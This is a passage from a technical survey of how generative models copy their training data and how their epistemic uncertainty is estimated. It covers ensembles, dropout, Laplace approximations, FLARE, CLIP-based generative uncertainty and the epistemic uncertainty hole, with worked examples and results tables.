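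Experiments reported in May 2026 used 2,048 to 16,384 training images from CIFAR-10. With more images, copying began later, in proportion to the number of images, and then increased more slowly. The model also reached better fidelity before it began to copy. Larger networks reached better fidelity too, but they began to copy sooner. The ratio of parameters to examples therefore cannot predict how well a model will do.

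Marion and Wu had expected the distance between generated and real images to fall until copying began and then rise. In the run they describe in detail, with 2,048 images, it fell, rose and fell again, a pattern known as double descent. During the rise, the training loss was low but the generated images were far from the real distribution. They suspected that the network was learning to handle different noise levels at different times, but found no such pattern in the losses at separate noise levels. They point to a similar bump in the results of Bonnaire and colleagues but did not see one in their own ImageNet experiments, so it may be peculiar to small datasets or particular settings. Until someone explains the bump, comparing models after a fixed number of training steps is risky, because one model may be at its peak when another is already past it.

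They also found that FID was nearly the same whether they compared the generated images with training or test images, even after the model had begun to copy. This happens because the square root of FID is a true distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality. If the training and test sets are 1 apart and the generated images are 5 from the training set, the generated images must be between 4 and 6 from the test set. If a model copies the training set perfectly, its images are at distance 0 from that set and at most 1 from the test set. Holding out test images exposes overfitting in a classifier, but it does little to reveal copying when the measure is FID.

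FID does sometimes rise when a model copies its training data. When Favero and colleagues trained on 16,384 images, FID reached its minimum about when copying began and then rose. They compared the output with all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, which contain variety that the training subset lacks. But Gu and colleagues found that FID was close to its best for models that copied a large share of their training data.

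The loss on held-out images is a better warning. Bonnaire and colleagues found that it began to rise some time before the first copies appeared. But Marion and Wu note that it is a poor guide to how good the images look. Another check is to measure the distance from each generated image to its nearest neighbour in the training set and in an equally large set not used in training. Wang and colleagues did this with their two subsets. If the training images are consistently closer, the model is copying to some extent.

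### Patterns that are neither copies nor new

In the transition from copying training examples to learning from them, some models repeatedly generate the same image even though it is not in the training set. *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) calls these images spurious patterns, a term from the study of associative memories. These are networks that store patterns and retrieve them from partial or noisy versions. When such a network has to store too many patterns, it begins to retrieve patterns that were never stored, including mixtures of the stored ones.

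Pham and colleagues classified a generated image as memorized if it had near duplicates in both the training set and the rest of the output, spurious if it had them only in the output, and new if it had them in neither. For example, a model trained on pictures of clothing repeatedly generated a spurious image of a shirt with one sleeve, although the shirts in the training set had two sleeves or none.

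The two-point example shows how such a pattern can arise. When σ is above 1, the noisy versions of −1 and 1 overlap so much that the density has a single peak at 0, where there is no training point. A network that never learns to separate the two points at lower noise levels could keep pulling samples towards 0, and would then generate 0 repeatedly.

On all four image collections that Pham and colleagues tried, spurious patterns were most common at the transition from copying training images to generating new ones. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026), a thesis that extends this work, reports that the peak for photographs of churches came at about 4,900 training images. Wider networks reached the peak with larger training sets because they could store more. Generating twice as many images revealed more spurious patterns around the peak, so the count also depends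 on how many images are generated.

Pham and colleagues see these patterns as the first sign that a model can create something new. They are still errors if the goal is an accurate distribution, because the model concentrates probability on one image when the true distribution would spread it over many. Checking only for copies of training images would miss them, so evaluators also need to compare the generated samples with one another.

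### When disagreement shrinks for the wrong reason

Copying can make the members of an ensemble agree more when they have less data, although an ensemble is supposed to reveal a shortage of data through greater disagreement. Suppose five large networks with different random starts all train on the points −1 and 1 until they reach the exact minimum. They all learn the same function, tanh(y/σ²), and turn the same noise into the same output. Because they don't disagree, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero, even though two points give almost no information about the distribution. A sixth network trained on two fresh points, such as −0.4 and 0.9, would turn that noise into a different output.

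Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) observed this with photographs in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*. They trained networks of different sizes on the same subsets of CIFAR-10 and gave them the same starting noise. They measured agreement as the share of 10,000 pairs of outputs that a copy-detection program judged to be very similar. With small training sets, agreement was high because all the networks were reproducing the same training images, and their output closely matched that of the exact formula. Agreement fell with more data, then rose again with still more, when the networks agreed on new images. When trained on all of CIFAR-10, even the two least similar of seven diffusion models agreed on about 70% of the images.

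Models trained on the same data therefore agree closely both when they have learned the most and when they have learned the least. When Zhang and colleagues took a model already trained on other photographs and fine-tuned only part of it on a small subset, it copied less than a model trained from scratch on that subset. The two models also agreed less, so in this case lower agreement accompanied a better model.

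In the ring experiment by Morales and colleagues, the bands kept widening as the training set shrank to 2,500 points, so copying had evidently not yet made the models alike. With a larger network, longer training or only a few dozen points, copying could make the bands narrower again. If the 30 models shared one training set, as seems likely, this narrowing would look the same as an improvement.

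Separate training sets prevent this mistake, because models that copy different examples produce different output. But they don't reveal shared bias, as the grammar experiment showed, and they leave less data for each model. If a developer divides 10,000 photographs into ten sets, each model trains on only 1,000. Those models may all copy their examples, and so disagree strongly, even if a single model trained on all 10,000 would not copy. The disagreement is real, but it comes from models much worse than the one the developer would use. Two sets of 5,000 produce models closer to the final one, but a single pair gives only a rough estimate of how much such models vary.

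## How is a generative model's epistemic uncertainty estimated?

Training models on separate subsets of the data shows how much they disagree, but each model then has too little data. Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore use the full training set and look for other weights (the parameters that training adjusts) that fit it about as well as the trained ones. The training set determines an output if all these weights lead to nearly the same one, but not if they lead to different ones.

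Bayes' rule makes "about as well" precise:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ).

Here p(D | θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the training set D, and the prior p(θ) is how plausible those weights were before any data were used. The result, p(θ | D), is called the posterior. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a network with millions of weights, so every practical method approximates it, for example with a few separately trained networks, random changes to one network, or a Gaussian distribution around its weights.

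### Separating the weights from the noise

Samples from one model all come from the same weights, so even with many samples, we can't learn from their variation what other weights would have produced.

Having a model predict its own variance does not help estimate its epistemic uncertainty. In flow matching, a relative of diffusion, a network learns the velocity that carries each point from noise to data. *Posterior Flow Matching* (2026) has the network predict both the mean and the variance of this velocity. Halfway between two clusters, some paths lead to one cluster and some to the other, so the variance is aleatoric and stays large even with unlimited training data.

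Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires several sets of weights and several samples from each. We average the samples for each set, then calculate the variance of the averages. *Uncertainty-Aware Distribution-to-Distribution Flow Matching for Scientific Imaging* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this variance includes sampling noise, equal to the aleatoric variance divided by the number of samples per set. Suppose the aleatoric variance is 1 and the epistemic variance is 0.05. With four samples per set, the estimate is on average 0.05 + 1/4 = 0.30, six times the true value. With 100 samples per set, it is on average 0.06, but generating 100 images for every set of weights is slow.

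One can subtract the expected noise, but this correction is imprecise when there are few samples. Wu and colleagues instead generate samples in pairs, using random noise ε for one and −ε for the other. If ε pushes one sample too high, −ε tends to push its partner too low, so averaging them cancels much of the noise.

Another solution is to give every set of weights the same noise and compare the outputs directly. This can mislead because two generators can produce the same distribution while turning the same noise into different samples. For example, a generator that outputs its noise z and one that outputs −z both produce a standard normal distribution. Diffusion models are less prone to this problem. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the scores at all noise levels determine which sample each starting noise becomes, so two models with the same noise schedule that produce different outputs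 from the same noise must have learned different scores.

### Ensembles

The most direct approach is a deep ensemble, but training every member in full takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model* (2024), Chan, Molina and Metzler took 441 minutes to train ten small diffusion models on lung scans, about nine times as long as a single network took. This is rarely practical for models that take weeks to train.

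The variance between the members' averages can miss disagreement about the shape of a distribution. Suppose one face generator makes only 50-year-olds, and another makes 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds in equal numbers. Both have an average age of 50, so the variance between the averages is zero.

Mutual information detects such differences. It compares the entropy of the pooled distribution with the average entropy of the members, where entropy is the average of −log p and measures how unpredictable an outcome is:

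mutual information = H(pooled distribution) − average of H(member).

Half of the pooled faces are aged 50, a quarter 20 and a quarter 80, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. The members' own entropies are 0 and 1 bit, which average 0.5, so the mutual information is 1 bit. That is the maximum for two equally weighted members, and for M members the maximum is log₂ M. Once the members' distributions no longer overlap, moving them further apart does not change the mutual information.

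Entropy is easiest to calculate for models that give the probability of any output, such as normalizing flows. *Normalizing Flow Ensembles for Rich Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Modeling* (Berry and Meger, 2023) uses ensembles of flows that predict a distribution of outcomes for a given input, such as the next position of a robot. In one design, each member transforms the same starting distribution differently, and the entropies have to be estimated from samples. In the other, all members share one transformation but start from different Gaussians. Because an invertible transformation does not change mutual information, the mutual information can be calculated from the starting Gaussians, whose individual entropies have an exact formula. This design divides the number of samples needed by the number of members.

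To save memory, Berry and Meger made all five ensemble members from one network, switching off a different fixed set of its units for each. The members therefore shared many weights and could also make the same mistakes.

Two ensembles of flows used mutual information, their estimate of epistemic uncertainty, to choose which data to collect. Starting from 100 or 200 examples, each ensemble rated 1,000 candidate inputs per round and added the ten with the highest epistemic uncertainty to its training data. On a simple problem with two possible outcomes for each input, the ensembles' average KL divergence from the truth after 100 rounds was 0.14 and 0.18, compared with 1.07 for a single flow that chose inputs by total entropy. On a simulated hopping robot, the relative difference was much smaller, with about 108 for both ensembles and 120 for the single flow. The single flow also had no other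 members to average with, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the uncertainty estimates.

### Cheaper ways to vary the weights

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. If it stays on during generation, every pass uses a slightly different network, which gives a large ensemble from a single training run. But the spread of the outputs depends partly on the share of units the developer chooses to switch off. Dropout can also make the outputs worse. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, reconstructions with dropout had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.3 decibels, compared with 35.0 for the ten-member ensemble.

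Wan, Qu and Liu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation*, argue that errors in a diffusion model's predictions act like extra noise, making each denoising step more random than intended. At every step, they run the network several times with dropout, measure the variance of its predictions, and add less fresh noise to compensate. The share of generated molecules in which every atom had the right number of bonds rose from 82.0% to 87.2% for one model, and by one or two percentage points for two others.

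These gains show that reducing the noise helped, but not that dropout measured epistemic uncertainty correctly. Wan and colleagues treat the error at each step as a fresh random draw, but a trained network uses the same weights at every step and may err in the same direction many times. Reducing the noise cannot correct that bias. Wan and colleagues also define epistemic uncertainty more broadly than usual, to include noise in the training data.

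Another substitute is to save snapshots of a network's weights late in training, fit a Gaussian to them, and draw new weights from it. In the usual version, known as SWAG, all the snapshots come from one run, so they cover only the area around one solution and miss others that different random starts would find.

Chan and colleagues used a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, to turn each draw of random noise into a complete set of weights for a diffusion model. They drew ten sets of weights and generated 100 images with each. Training took 48.5 minutes, compared with 47 for the dropout model, and the reconstructions were about as good as the ensemble's.

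Another test added metal implants to a scan, although the training data contained none. The epistemic maps from the hypernetwork and the ensemble highlighted the implants, but the dropout map did not. In a weather forecast with an artificial hot spot over Canada, the hypernetwork isolated the hot spot best. Each test shows one altered image, so the tests illustrate the method more than they measure its reliability.

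In theory, a hypernetwork could reach an equally low loss by always producing the same good weights, whatever its noise input, because the training loss rewards accurate predictions but not variety among the weights. Its estimated epistemic uncertainty would then be zero. Chan and colleagues argue that this does not happen, because many different weights fit the data. Hypernetworks can also become too large, since the last layer grows with the number of weights it produces. With 100 units feeding that layer, generating a million weights takes about 100 million parameters.

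### The Laplace approximation

All these substitutes except the snapshots require dropout layers or special training. The Laplace approximation works on a model that is already trained. It assumes that the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, and finds its width from the curvature of the loss. The more sharply the loss rises when a weight changes, the narrower the range of values for that weight that fits the data, and the narrower the Gaussian.

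Let L be the loss summed over the training examples, in units where exp(−L) is proportional to the probability of the data. Near the trained weights θ̂, the loss is approximately a bowl:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂),

where the matrix H contains the second derivatives. With a flat prior, the posterior is then a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹.

More data make the Gaussian narrower because each example adds curvature to the loss. Suppose we estimate the mean θ of a normal distribution with variance 1. The loss is ½Σ(xᵢ − θ)², and its second derivative is n, so the posterior variance is the inverse, 1/n. The standard deviation is 0.1 with 100 examples and 0.01 with 10,000, the same as the usual standard errors of the mean.

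The calculation has to use the sum of the losses, not their average, because the average's curvature would not grow with n. Gupta and colleagues give a formula with the average in one place. This matters little for ranking samples from one model, but it would matter for comparing models trained on different amounts of data. Diffusion models also train on many noisy copies of each example, and counting every copy as a separate example would make the Gaussian much too narrow.

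A small training set leaves many directions in which the loss is flat. For instance, if the output depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. The variance in that direction would be infinite, so developers add a small number λ to the curvature, which limits the variance to 1/λ. Gupta and colleagues use λ = 10⁻⁶, so the variance in a completely flat direction is a million. The variance therefore depends mostly on λ in the directions that the data constrain least.

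The approximation describes only one bowl, so it misses solutions elsewhere, as the snapshots do. The matrix H is also too large to calculate in full, since it has 10¹⁶ entries for a model with 100 million weights. The usual shortcut is to vary only the weights in the last layer and treat the others as exact.

Wu and colleagues compared dropout, snapshots and a Laplace approximation in a flow-matching model that predicts how drugs change the appearance of cells. They wanted to detect images from unfamiliar conditions that the model got badly wrong. Epistemic uncertainty tended to be lower for these images than for familiar ones, so they used low uncertainty as the warning sign. When they tested unfamiliar drugs using dropout with paired noise, uncertainty was lower for the unfamiliar image than for the familiar one in 81% of comparisons. The figures were 73% for dropout with ordinary sampling,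 68% for snapshots and 64% for Laplace.

In another test, with images of altered brightness, the figure was 89% with paired noise but 42% with ordinary sampling, so the two dropout estimates changed in opposite directions. Leaked sampling noise probably explains the difference. Aleatoric uncertainty was higher for most of the altered images, and with four samples, a quarter of it enters the ordinary epistemic estimate. Wu and colleagues attribute the low epistemic uncertainty to overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs and advise checking in each new setting whether it rises or falls.

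### FLARE

A diffusion model applies its network dozens or hundreds of times to make one sample, so an error in the weights can affect every step. BayesDiff (Kou et al., 2024) was an early attempt to track this effect. It uses a last-layer Laplace approximation, draws new weights at every step, and tracks the image's variance through to the final step. But Gupta and colleagues point out that this variance includes the noise the sampler adds on purpose, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks data.

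Their own method, FLARE (Fisher–Laplace Randomized Estimator), leaves this noise out. A denoising step has the form

xₜ₋₁ = aₜxₜ − bₜε(xₜ) + fresh noise,

where ε(xₜ) is the network's prediction of the noise in xₜ, and the noise schedule fixes the numbers aₜ and bₜ. Time runs backwards, so x₀ is the finished sample. For the epistemic part, FLARE uses the Jacobian Jₜ, a table of how strongly each predicted value responds to a small change in each weight. If Σ is the covariance of the weights from the Laplace approximation, uncertainty about the weights adds

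bₜ²JₜΣJₜᵀ

to the covariance of the sample at this step. FLARE adds up these contributions with the recursion

Vₜ₋₁ = aₜ²Vₜ + bₜ²JₜΣJₜᵀ.

V starts at zero because the starting noise doesn't depend on the model's weights. Summing the variances of all the values in the final sample gives a single score.

Suppose there is one weight with variance 0.01, the prediction changes twice as much as the weight, and at every step a = 1.1 and b = 0.5. Each step then multiplies V by 1.1² = 1.21 and adds 0.5² × 2² × 0.01 = 0.01. Starting from zero, V is 0.01 after one step, 0.0221 after two, and about 0.037 after three.

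The recursion makes two simplifications. First, it ignores any correlation between the new error and the accumulated one, which may arise because the same weights act at every step. Gupta and colleagues estimated the missing term for 80 samples on each of two small datasets and found that it changed the score by less than 0.03%. Second, the recursion has no term for how the network's prediction changes when an earlier error has altered its input. A good denoiser would correct part of a small deviation, but it might enlarge a deviation that occurs halfway between two clusters. The estimate by Gupta and colleagues does not test this second simplification.

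To avoid calculating the full curvature matrix, FLARE picks a random subset of weights from all layers and treats the rest as exact. For one dataset, the model had 72,496 weights, so the full matrix would have had 5.3 billion entries. FLARE used 4,412 of the weights, which reduced the matrix to 19 million entries. Varying only the 10,320 weights in the last layer would have required a larger matrix and left out all uncertainty about the earlier layers. In a test with different subset sizes, results were already stable with 10% to 30% of the weights.

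Gupta and colleagues prove that the error of this shortcut shrinks as one over the square root of the number of chosen weights, but the theorem they rely on requires at least as many chosen weights as there are numbers in the training set. This model's training set had 640,000 numbers (8,000 series of 80 values), far more than the number of weights in the model. The condition is therefore not met, and the evidence for FLARE comes from the experiments.

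These used three kinds of artificial time series: sine waves, chirps (waves whose frequency rises) and damped waves. Gupta and colleagues discarded the most uncertain samples, keeping half of the sine waves and a quarter of the chirps. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the generated series from real ones. For example, if its accuracy fell from 70% to 55% after filtering, filtering had closed 75% of the gap to the 50% expected from guessing. The last-layer method in the table uses the same recursion as FLARE.

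| Share of gap closed | BayesDiff | Last-layer Laplace | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 13% | 47% | 93% |
| Chirps | 42% | 59% | 74% |
| Damped waves | 10% | −19% | 85% |

FLARE did best on all three, although the paper gives 76% for the damped waves in its text and 85% in its table. Leaving out the sampling noise was not enough by itself, since the last-layer method also left it out but made the damped waves easier to tell from real ones. On points from nine clusters in a plane, FLARE gave high uncertainty to samples that fell between clusters, while BayesDiff gave many of them low uncertainty.

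The models were tiny, and Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested the method on images. Filtering also depends only on how the scores rank the samples, so the same samples would remain if every estimate were ten times too small. These results therefore do not show that the estimates are the right size or change correctly with the amount of data.

### Comparing images instead of pixels

With images, we also have to decide what counts as a difference. The simplest choice is the variance of each pixel, but this can mislead when objects can move. Suppose two sets of weights turn the same noise into a white disc on a black background, but the second places it a full diameter further to the right. Every pixel in both discs differs, although the pictures show the same thing. If the second set instead produced a square that just enclosed the first disc, only the corners would differ. The average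 pixel variance is about seven times as high for the moved disc as for the square.

*Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in photographs. BayesDiff gave its highest uncertainty mostly to images with cluttered backgrounds and its lowest to images with plain ones. The paper's own method did the same when applied to pixels. Pixel-wise maps make more sense for reconstructing a scan, where the measurements largely fix the position of each object.

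Their solution is to compare the content of the images:

1. Generate an image from some starting noise with the trained weights.
2. Draw five sets of last-layer weights from a Laplace approximation, and generate an image with each from the same noise. The weights stay the same throughout each generation, unlike in BayesDiff.
3. Use CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, to turn each image into a list of features that describe what it shows.
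4. Calculate the variance of each feature across the images and combine the variances into one entropy, the generative uncertainty.

To test whether this score identifies poor images, Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 ImageNet images and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. They compared this with keeping a random 10,000 and with selecting images by realism score, which measures how close an image's features are to those of real images. The results for one diffusion model are averages over three runs.

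| Images kept | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.46 | 60.9% | 73.8% |
| Lowest BayesDiff uncertainty | 9.16 | 61.8% | 73.7% |
| Lowest generative uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Highest realism score | 8.24 | 70.3% | 69.1% |

Selecting images by generative uncertainty reduced FID by 17% compared with random selection, while BayesDiff reduced it by only 3%. The realism score raised precision much more but lost more variety. Combining the realism score with generative uncertainty lowered FID further, to 7.60, so the two scores apparently detect partly different faults.

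Images of some kinds of object have higher uncertainty than others, so filtering removes more of them and distorts the learned distribution. This is acceptable for someone who wants a few good pictures, but not for someone who needs each kind in the right proportion. The method also depends on CLIP, which can miss errors that its features do not represent and is unsuitable for data such as molecules.

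Generating five extra images raises the number of network evaluations per picture from 50 to 300. Jazbec and colleagues found that one extra image, made in 25 steps, gave most of the benefit. With another diffusion model, this reduced version reached an FID of 10.36, compared with 10.14 for the full method and 11.31 for random selection.

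## Do the estimates rise when data are removed?

Nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty of a large model, so we can't compare an estimate with it. But we can check how the estimate changes when we remove training examples. The model then has less evidence about the distribution, so a valid estimate should rise on average.

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, turned this into a formal requirement and proved that exact Bayesian inference meets it when mutual information is the measure. Let Y be the outcome to predict, Y′ a new training example and θ the weights. The expected drop in epistemic uncertainty from adding the example is

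I(Y; Y′) − I(Y; Y′ | θ),

where I is mutual information, given the data already collected. For known weights, Y and Y′ are independent draws, so the second term is zero. The first term cannot be negative, so the uncertainty cannot rise on average.

A single surprising example can still raise the estimated uncertainty. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and we start out 90% sure that it favors heads. The variance of the unknown probability of heads is then 0.058. Seeing heads lowers the variance to 0.008, but seeing tails makes the two possibilities equally likely and raises it to 0.16. We expect heads 82% of the time, so the average variance after one toss is 0.035, down from 0.058.

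We calculated that average using the probabilities we expected for heads and tails. If the coin is really the second kind, it usually lands tails, and the average after one toss is 0.145. More data can therefore raise even an exact estimate for a while if the starting assumptions were wrong.

For simple models we can calculate the whole curve. In a linear regression with k uncorrelated inputs and n examples, the average epistemic variance is

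k / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²),

where σ₀² is the prior variance of each coefficient and σ² is the variance of the noise. If both are 1 and k is 10, the result is 10 with no data and 0.1 with 99 examples. It also rises with k, which suggests a second requirement, that a larger model should be more uncertain than a smaller one trained on the same data.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that mutual information falls roughly in proportion to 1/n when n is large and the model family contains the true distribution. Removing three quarters of the data should then make the estimate about four times as large. Most experiments check only whether the estimate rises, and an estimate that is always ten times too small would pass that check.

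### Two generative models that pass

Computed tomography (CT) reconstructs an image of the body from X-ray measurements taken in many directions. Using fewer directions exposes the patient to less radiation, but more images fit the measurements. In *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging*, Ekmekci and Cetin (2025) simulated scans with about a fifth of the usual dose and trained five copies of a GAN, from different random starts, to generate possible images for each scan. They generated 128 images per scan with each copy and used the variance among the five average images as their estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Averaging 128 images leaves only 1/128 of the aleatoric variance in this estimate.

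They trained one such ensemble on all 11,220 lung scans in their training set and others on 50%, 25% and 12.5% of them. The epistemic uncertainty, averaged over all pixels of the test images, fell as the training set grew. They plot the averages without giving numbers, so the result shows the direction of the change but not whether the uncertainty fell roughly in proportion to 1/n.

Some of the extra disagreement with small training sets may come from shorter training. The networks trained for ten epochs. If that held for every subset, those trained on 12.5% of the data received an eighth as many updates as those trained on all of it. The five members of each ensemble also trained on the same subset, so the estimate leaves out the variation between datasets.

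Ekmekci and Cetin then added two artificial metal implants, unlike anything in the training set, to a test image. The ensemble's reconstruction had visible errors, and the epistemic map highlighted both the implants and the errors around them. A second kind of generative model, trained on magnetic resonance images, gave a similar result when they added spikes to the raw measurements. Both tests are single examples, like the implant test by Chan and colleagues, so they do not show how often the map would highlight such errors.

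In *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, Berry, Brando and Meger (2024) trained an ensemble of five diffusion models on ImageNet, varying the number of images per class. One hundred classes had 1 image each, another 100 had 10 each, another 100 had 100 each, and the remaining 700 had about 1,300 each. To save computation, all members shared a pretrained network and each trained only the small layer that represents the class label, which reduced the number of trained parameters from 456 million to 512,000.

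To measure disagreement, Berry and colleagues gave all five members the same partly denoised image and compared their predictions for the next step. If Dᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the predictions of members i and j, and M is the number of members, the estimate is

−(1/M) Σᵢ ln[(1/M) Σⱼ exp(−Dᵢⱼ)].

The estimate is zero when all the predictions are the same and approaches ln M, where M is the number of members, when they are far apart. For five members, this maximum is 1.61. If the members run separately for many steps, their images drift so far apart that the estimate approaches the maximum. Berry and colleagues therefore measured it right after the members separated, near the end of denoising.

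Average uncertainty was higher for classes with fewer images, but the distributions overlapped, so a class with few images could have lower uncertainty than one with many. Each ensemble member drew its own random images for the scarce classes. The estimate therefore includes variation between datasets and avoids the false agreement that can arise when all members copy the same examples. It still leaves out uncertainty about the shared network.

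### The epistemic uncertainty hole

The clearest failures come from classifiers, which researchers have tested with much smaller training sets. *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021), an early comparison, covered a plain network and six uncertainty methods, including ensembles and dropout. The training sets had 1 to 5,000 images per class, drawn from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

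All seven methods became more confident as the training set grew, as they should. But most were miscalibrated on test images when the training set was small. (A classifier is calibrated if, for example, predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.) On the training images, all but one looked well calibrated at every training set size. The exception, which estimated uncertainty from the gradient of the loss, had the worst calibration on both training and test images.

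Valdenegro-Toro measured total confidence, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) separated the two. They trained ensembles of ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. Epistemic uncertainty rose with the number of training images up to about 1,000 and then fell, so the ensembles trained on the fewest images were among the least uncertain. Below that threshold, the estimate was also about the same for correctly and incorrectly classified images, so it didn't help identify errors.

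They found the same pattern with simpler networks on CIFAR-10, using either ensembles or dropout. Epistemic uncertainty was low for large networks trained on few examples, where it should have been highest, and they named this region the epistemic uncertainty hole. On MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, a network of fixed size became less uncertain with more data. Similarly, *Can we trust our models?* (2026), which tests whether epistemic uncertainty is itself calibrated, found that none of the Bayesian or ensemble methods was poorly calibrated on a simple dataset. A method that passes on an easy task may therefore fail on a harder one.

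The hole also affects the detection of unfamiliar inputs. In that region, the CIFAR-10 networks were less uncertain about photographs of house numbers, a type of image they had never seen, than about ordinary test images. Using high uncertainty to flag unfamiliar inputs would have worked worse than guessing.

Fellaji and colleagues later measured how often the requirement holds by training networks of several sizes on nested subsets, from 0.5% of the available data to all of it. The table shows how often moving to the next larger subset reduced each method's average epistemic uncertainty.

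| Method | MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% |
| Dropout with label smoothing | 78% | 55% | 38% |
| Evidential learning | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 100% | 97% | 98% |

On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble's uncertainty estimate fell more often than it rose when training data were removed. Failures were more common on the requirement that larger networks have higher uncertainty. Every method except the conflictual ensemble gave larger networks lower uncertainty in more than 80% of comparisons.

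Copies of a classifier trained on very little data can all agree because none of them has learned much. If ten networks each assign a probability of 10% to each of ten classes, the total uncertainty is at its maximum. But the networks agree perfectly, so their mutual information is zero, and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Label smoothing, a form of regularization that pushes predictions towards equal probabilities, makes this more likely, and it had the worst results in the table.

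Fellaji and colleagues argue that the failures must come from a poor approximation of the posterior, because the exact posterior would pass. That is a likely cause, but their proof averages over data distributed as the model predicts. As the coin example shows, a wrong prior can break the rule even when inference is exact.

Their remedy, the conflictual ensemble, trains the networks to disagree. Each network is biased towards a different class, as if its training data included one false example of that class for every 20 real examples. When there is little evidence, these biases produce different predictions, but real data mostly override them. Because the number of false examples grows with the number of real ones, a little disagreement would remain even with unlimited data. The amount depends on the ratio of false to real examples, which the developer chooses. The conflictual ensemble was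 about as accurate as an ordinary one.

### When more data makes a model less certain

Evidential learning trains a single network to output a distribution over the possible class probabilities and uses the width of that distribution as the epistemic uncertainty. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared it with five other methods on artificial data with two overlapping classes, for which they knew the true probabilities. As the training set grew from 250 to 10,000 points, the average uncertainty on test points rose for evidential learning but fell or stayed level for the other five methods.

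This disagrees with the table, where evidential learning usually passed. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond their few datasets, and the outcome may well depend on the task and settings. Other work raises doubts about evidential estimates more generally. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) compares them with a reference distribution for epistemic uncertainty and finds that they do not represent it faithfully. Jiménez and colleagues cite analyses in which regularization largely determined the size of the estimates, so they were meaningful only for comparing one input with another.

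Grefsrud and colleagues also tested points far from all the training data. The ordinary ensembles, the conflictual ensembles and dropout gave uncertainties close to zero there, whatever the size of the training set. Passing the test on familiar inputs therefore does not guarantee that a method will give high uncertainty where there are no training data.

### Would a generator fail in the same way?

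Language models are the generative models most similar to these classifiers, because they choose each token from a fixed list. Several copies trained on too little text might agree because they all predict words according to their overall frequencies.

Image generators have no list of classes, but they can share other defaults. For example, Wang and colleagues found that small training sets pull generated faces towards the average face. If the models in an ensemble share a default like this, or copy the same training images, the ensemble could look more certain than it should.

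The two generative experiments do not rule out a hole, because neither trained complete generators on a few hundred images, where a hole seems most likely. The smallest CT training set had about 1,400 images, while the CIFAR-10 ensembles failed below about 1,000. Berry and colleagues used as few as one image per class, but the network that did most of the generating had already been trained on far more.

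The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the collapse of epistemic uncertainty in large models as an open problem and uncertainty in generated text as the most important frontier. Two sentences can differ in every word and mean the same thing, so even the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty needs a new definition for generated text.

The requirement about model size is less convincing for generators. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found less disagreement among larger language models, but also lower error. Lower uncertainty in a larger model is a fault only if its accuracy has not improved to match.

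Developers can run the test on their own models by training small ensembles on nested subsets of the data. If the estimate stops rising as the subsets shrink, it is unreliable at those sizes. Every network should train until its held-out loss stops improving, so that undertraining is not mistaken for a lack of data.

### Random starts and resampled data

Most of these ensembles vary only the random start and leave out the variation between datasets. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* uses the bootstrap, a standard way of imitating new datasets when only one is available, to estimate how much they miss. The classic bootstrap draws n examples at random from the n available, with repeats, so each resampled dataset omits about 37% of them. The paper instead gives every example a random weight, so each network still trains on all the data.

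Let p be the class probabilities predicted by a network trained with one set of weights on the examples and one random start, and let H be the entropy. The total epistemic uncertainty is the sum of two parts:

resampling = H(average p over everything) − average over datasets of H(average p over starts),

random starts = average over datasets of [H(average p over starts) − average over starts of H(p)].

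Suppose two networks are trained on each of two reweighted datasets, from different random starts. On the first dataset, both networks are certain that the answer is yes. On the second, one is certain of yes and the other of no. The average over all four networks is 75% yes, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The averages for the two datasets have entropies of 0 and 1 bit, or 0.5 on average, and each network alone has an entropy of 0. Resampling therefore contributes 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits, and random starts contribute 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits.

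The experiments covered four classification tasks. Three of them each used 110 networks, ten trained on the original data and ten on each of ten reweighted datasets. The fourth, ImageNet, used 20. The table compares each quantity with the random-start part, using the slope of a line fitted across the test examples.

| Task | Training examples | Resampling part | Deep ensemble's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
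| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

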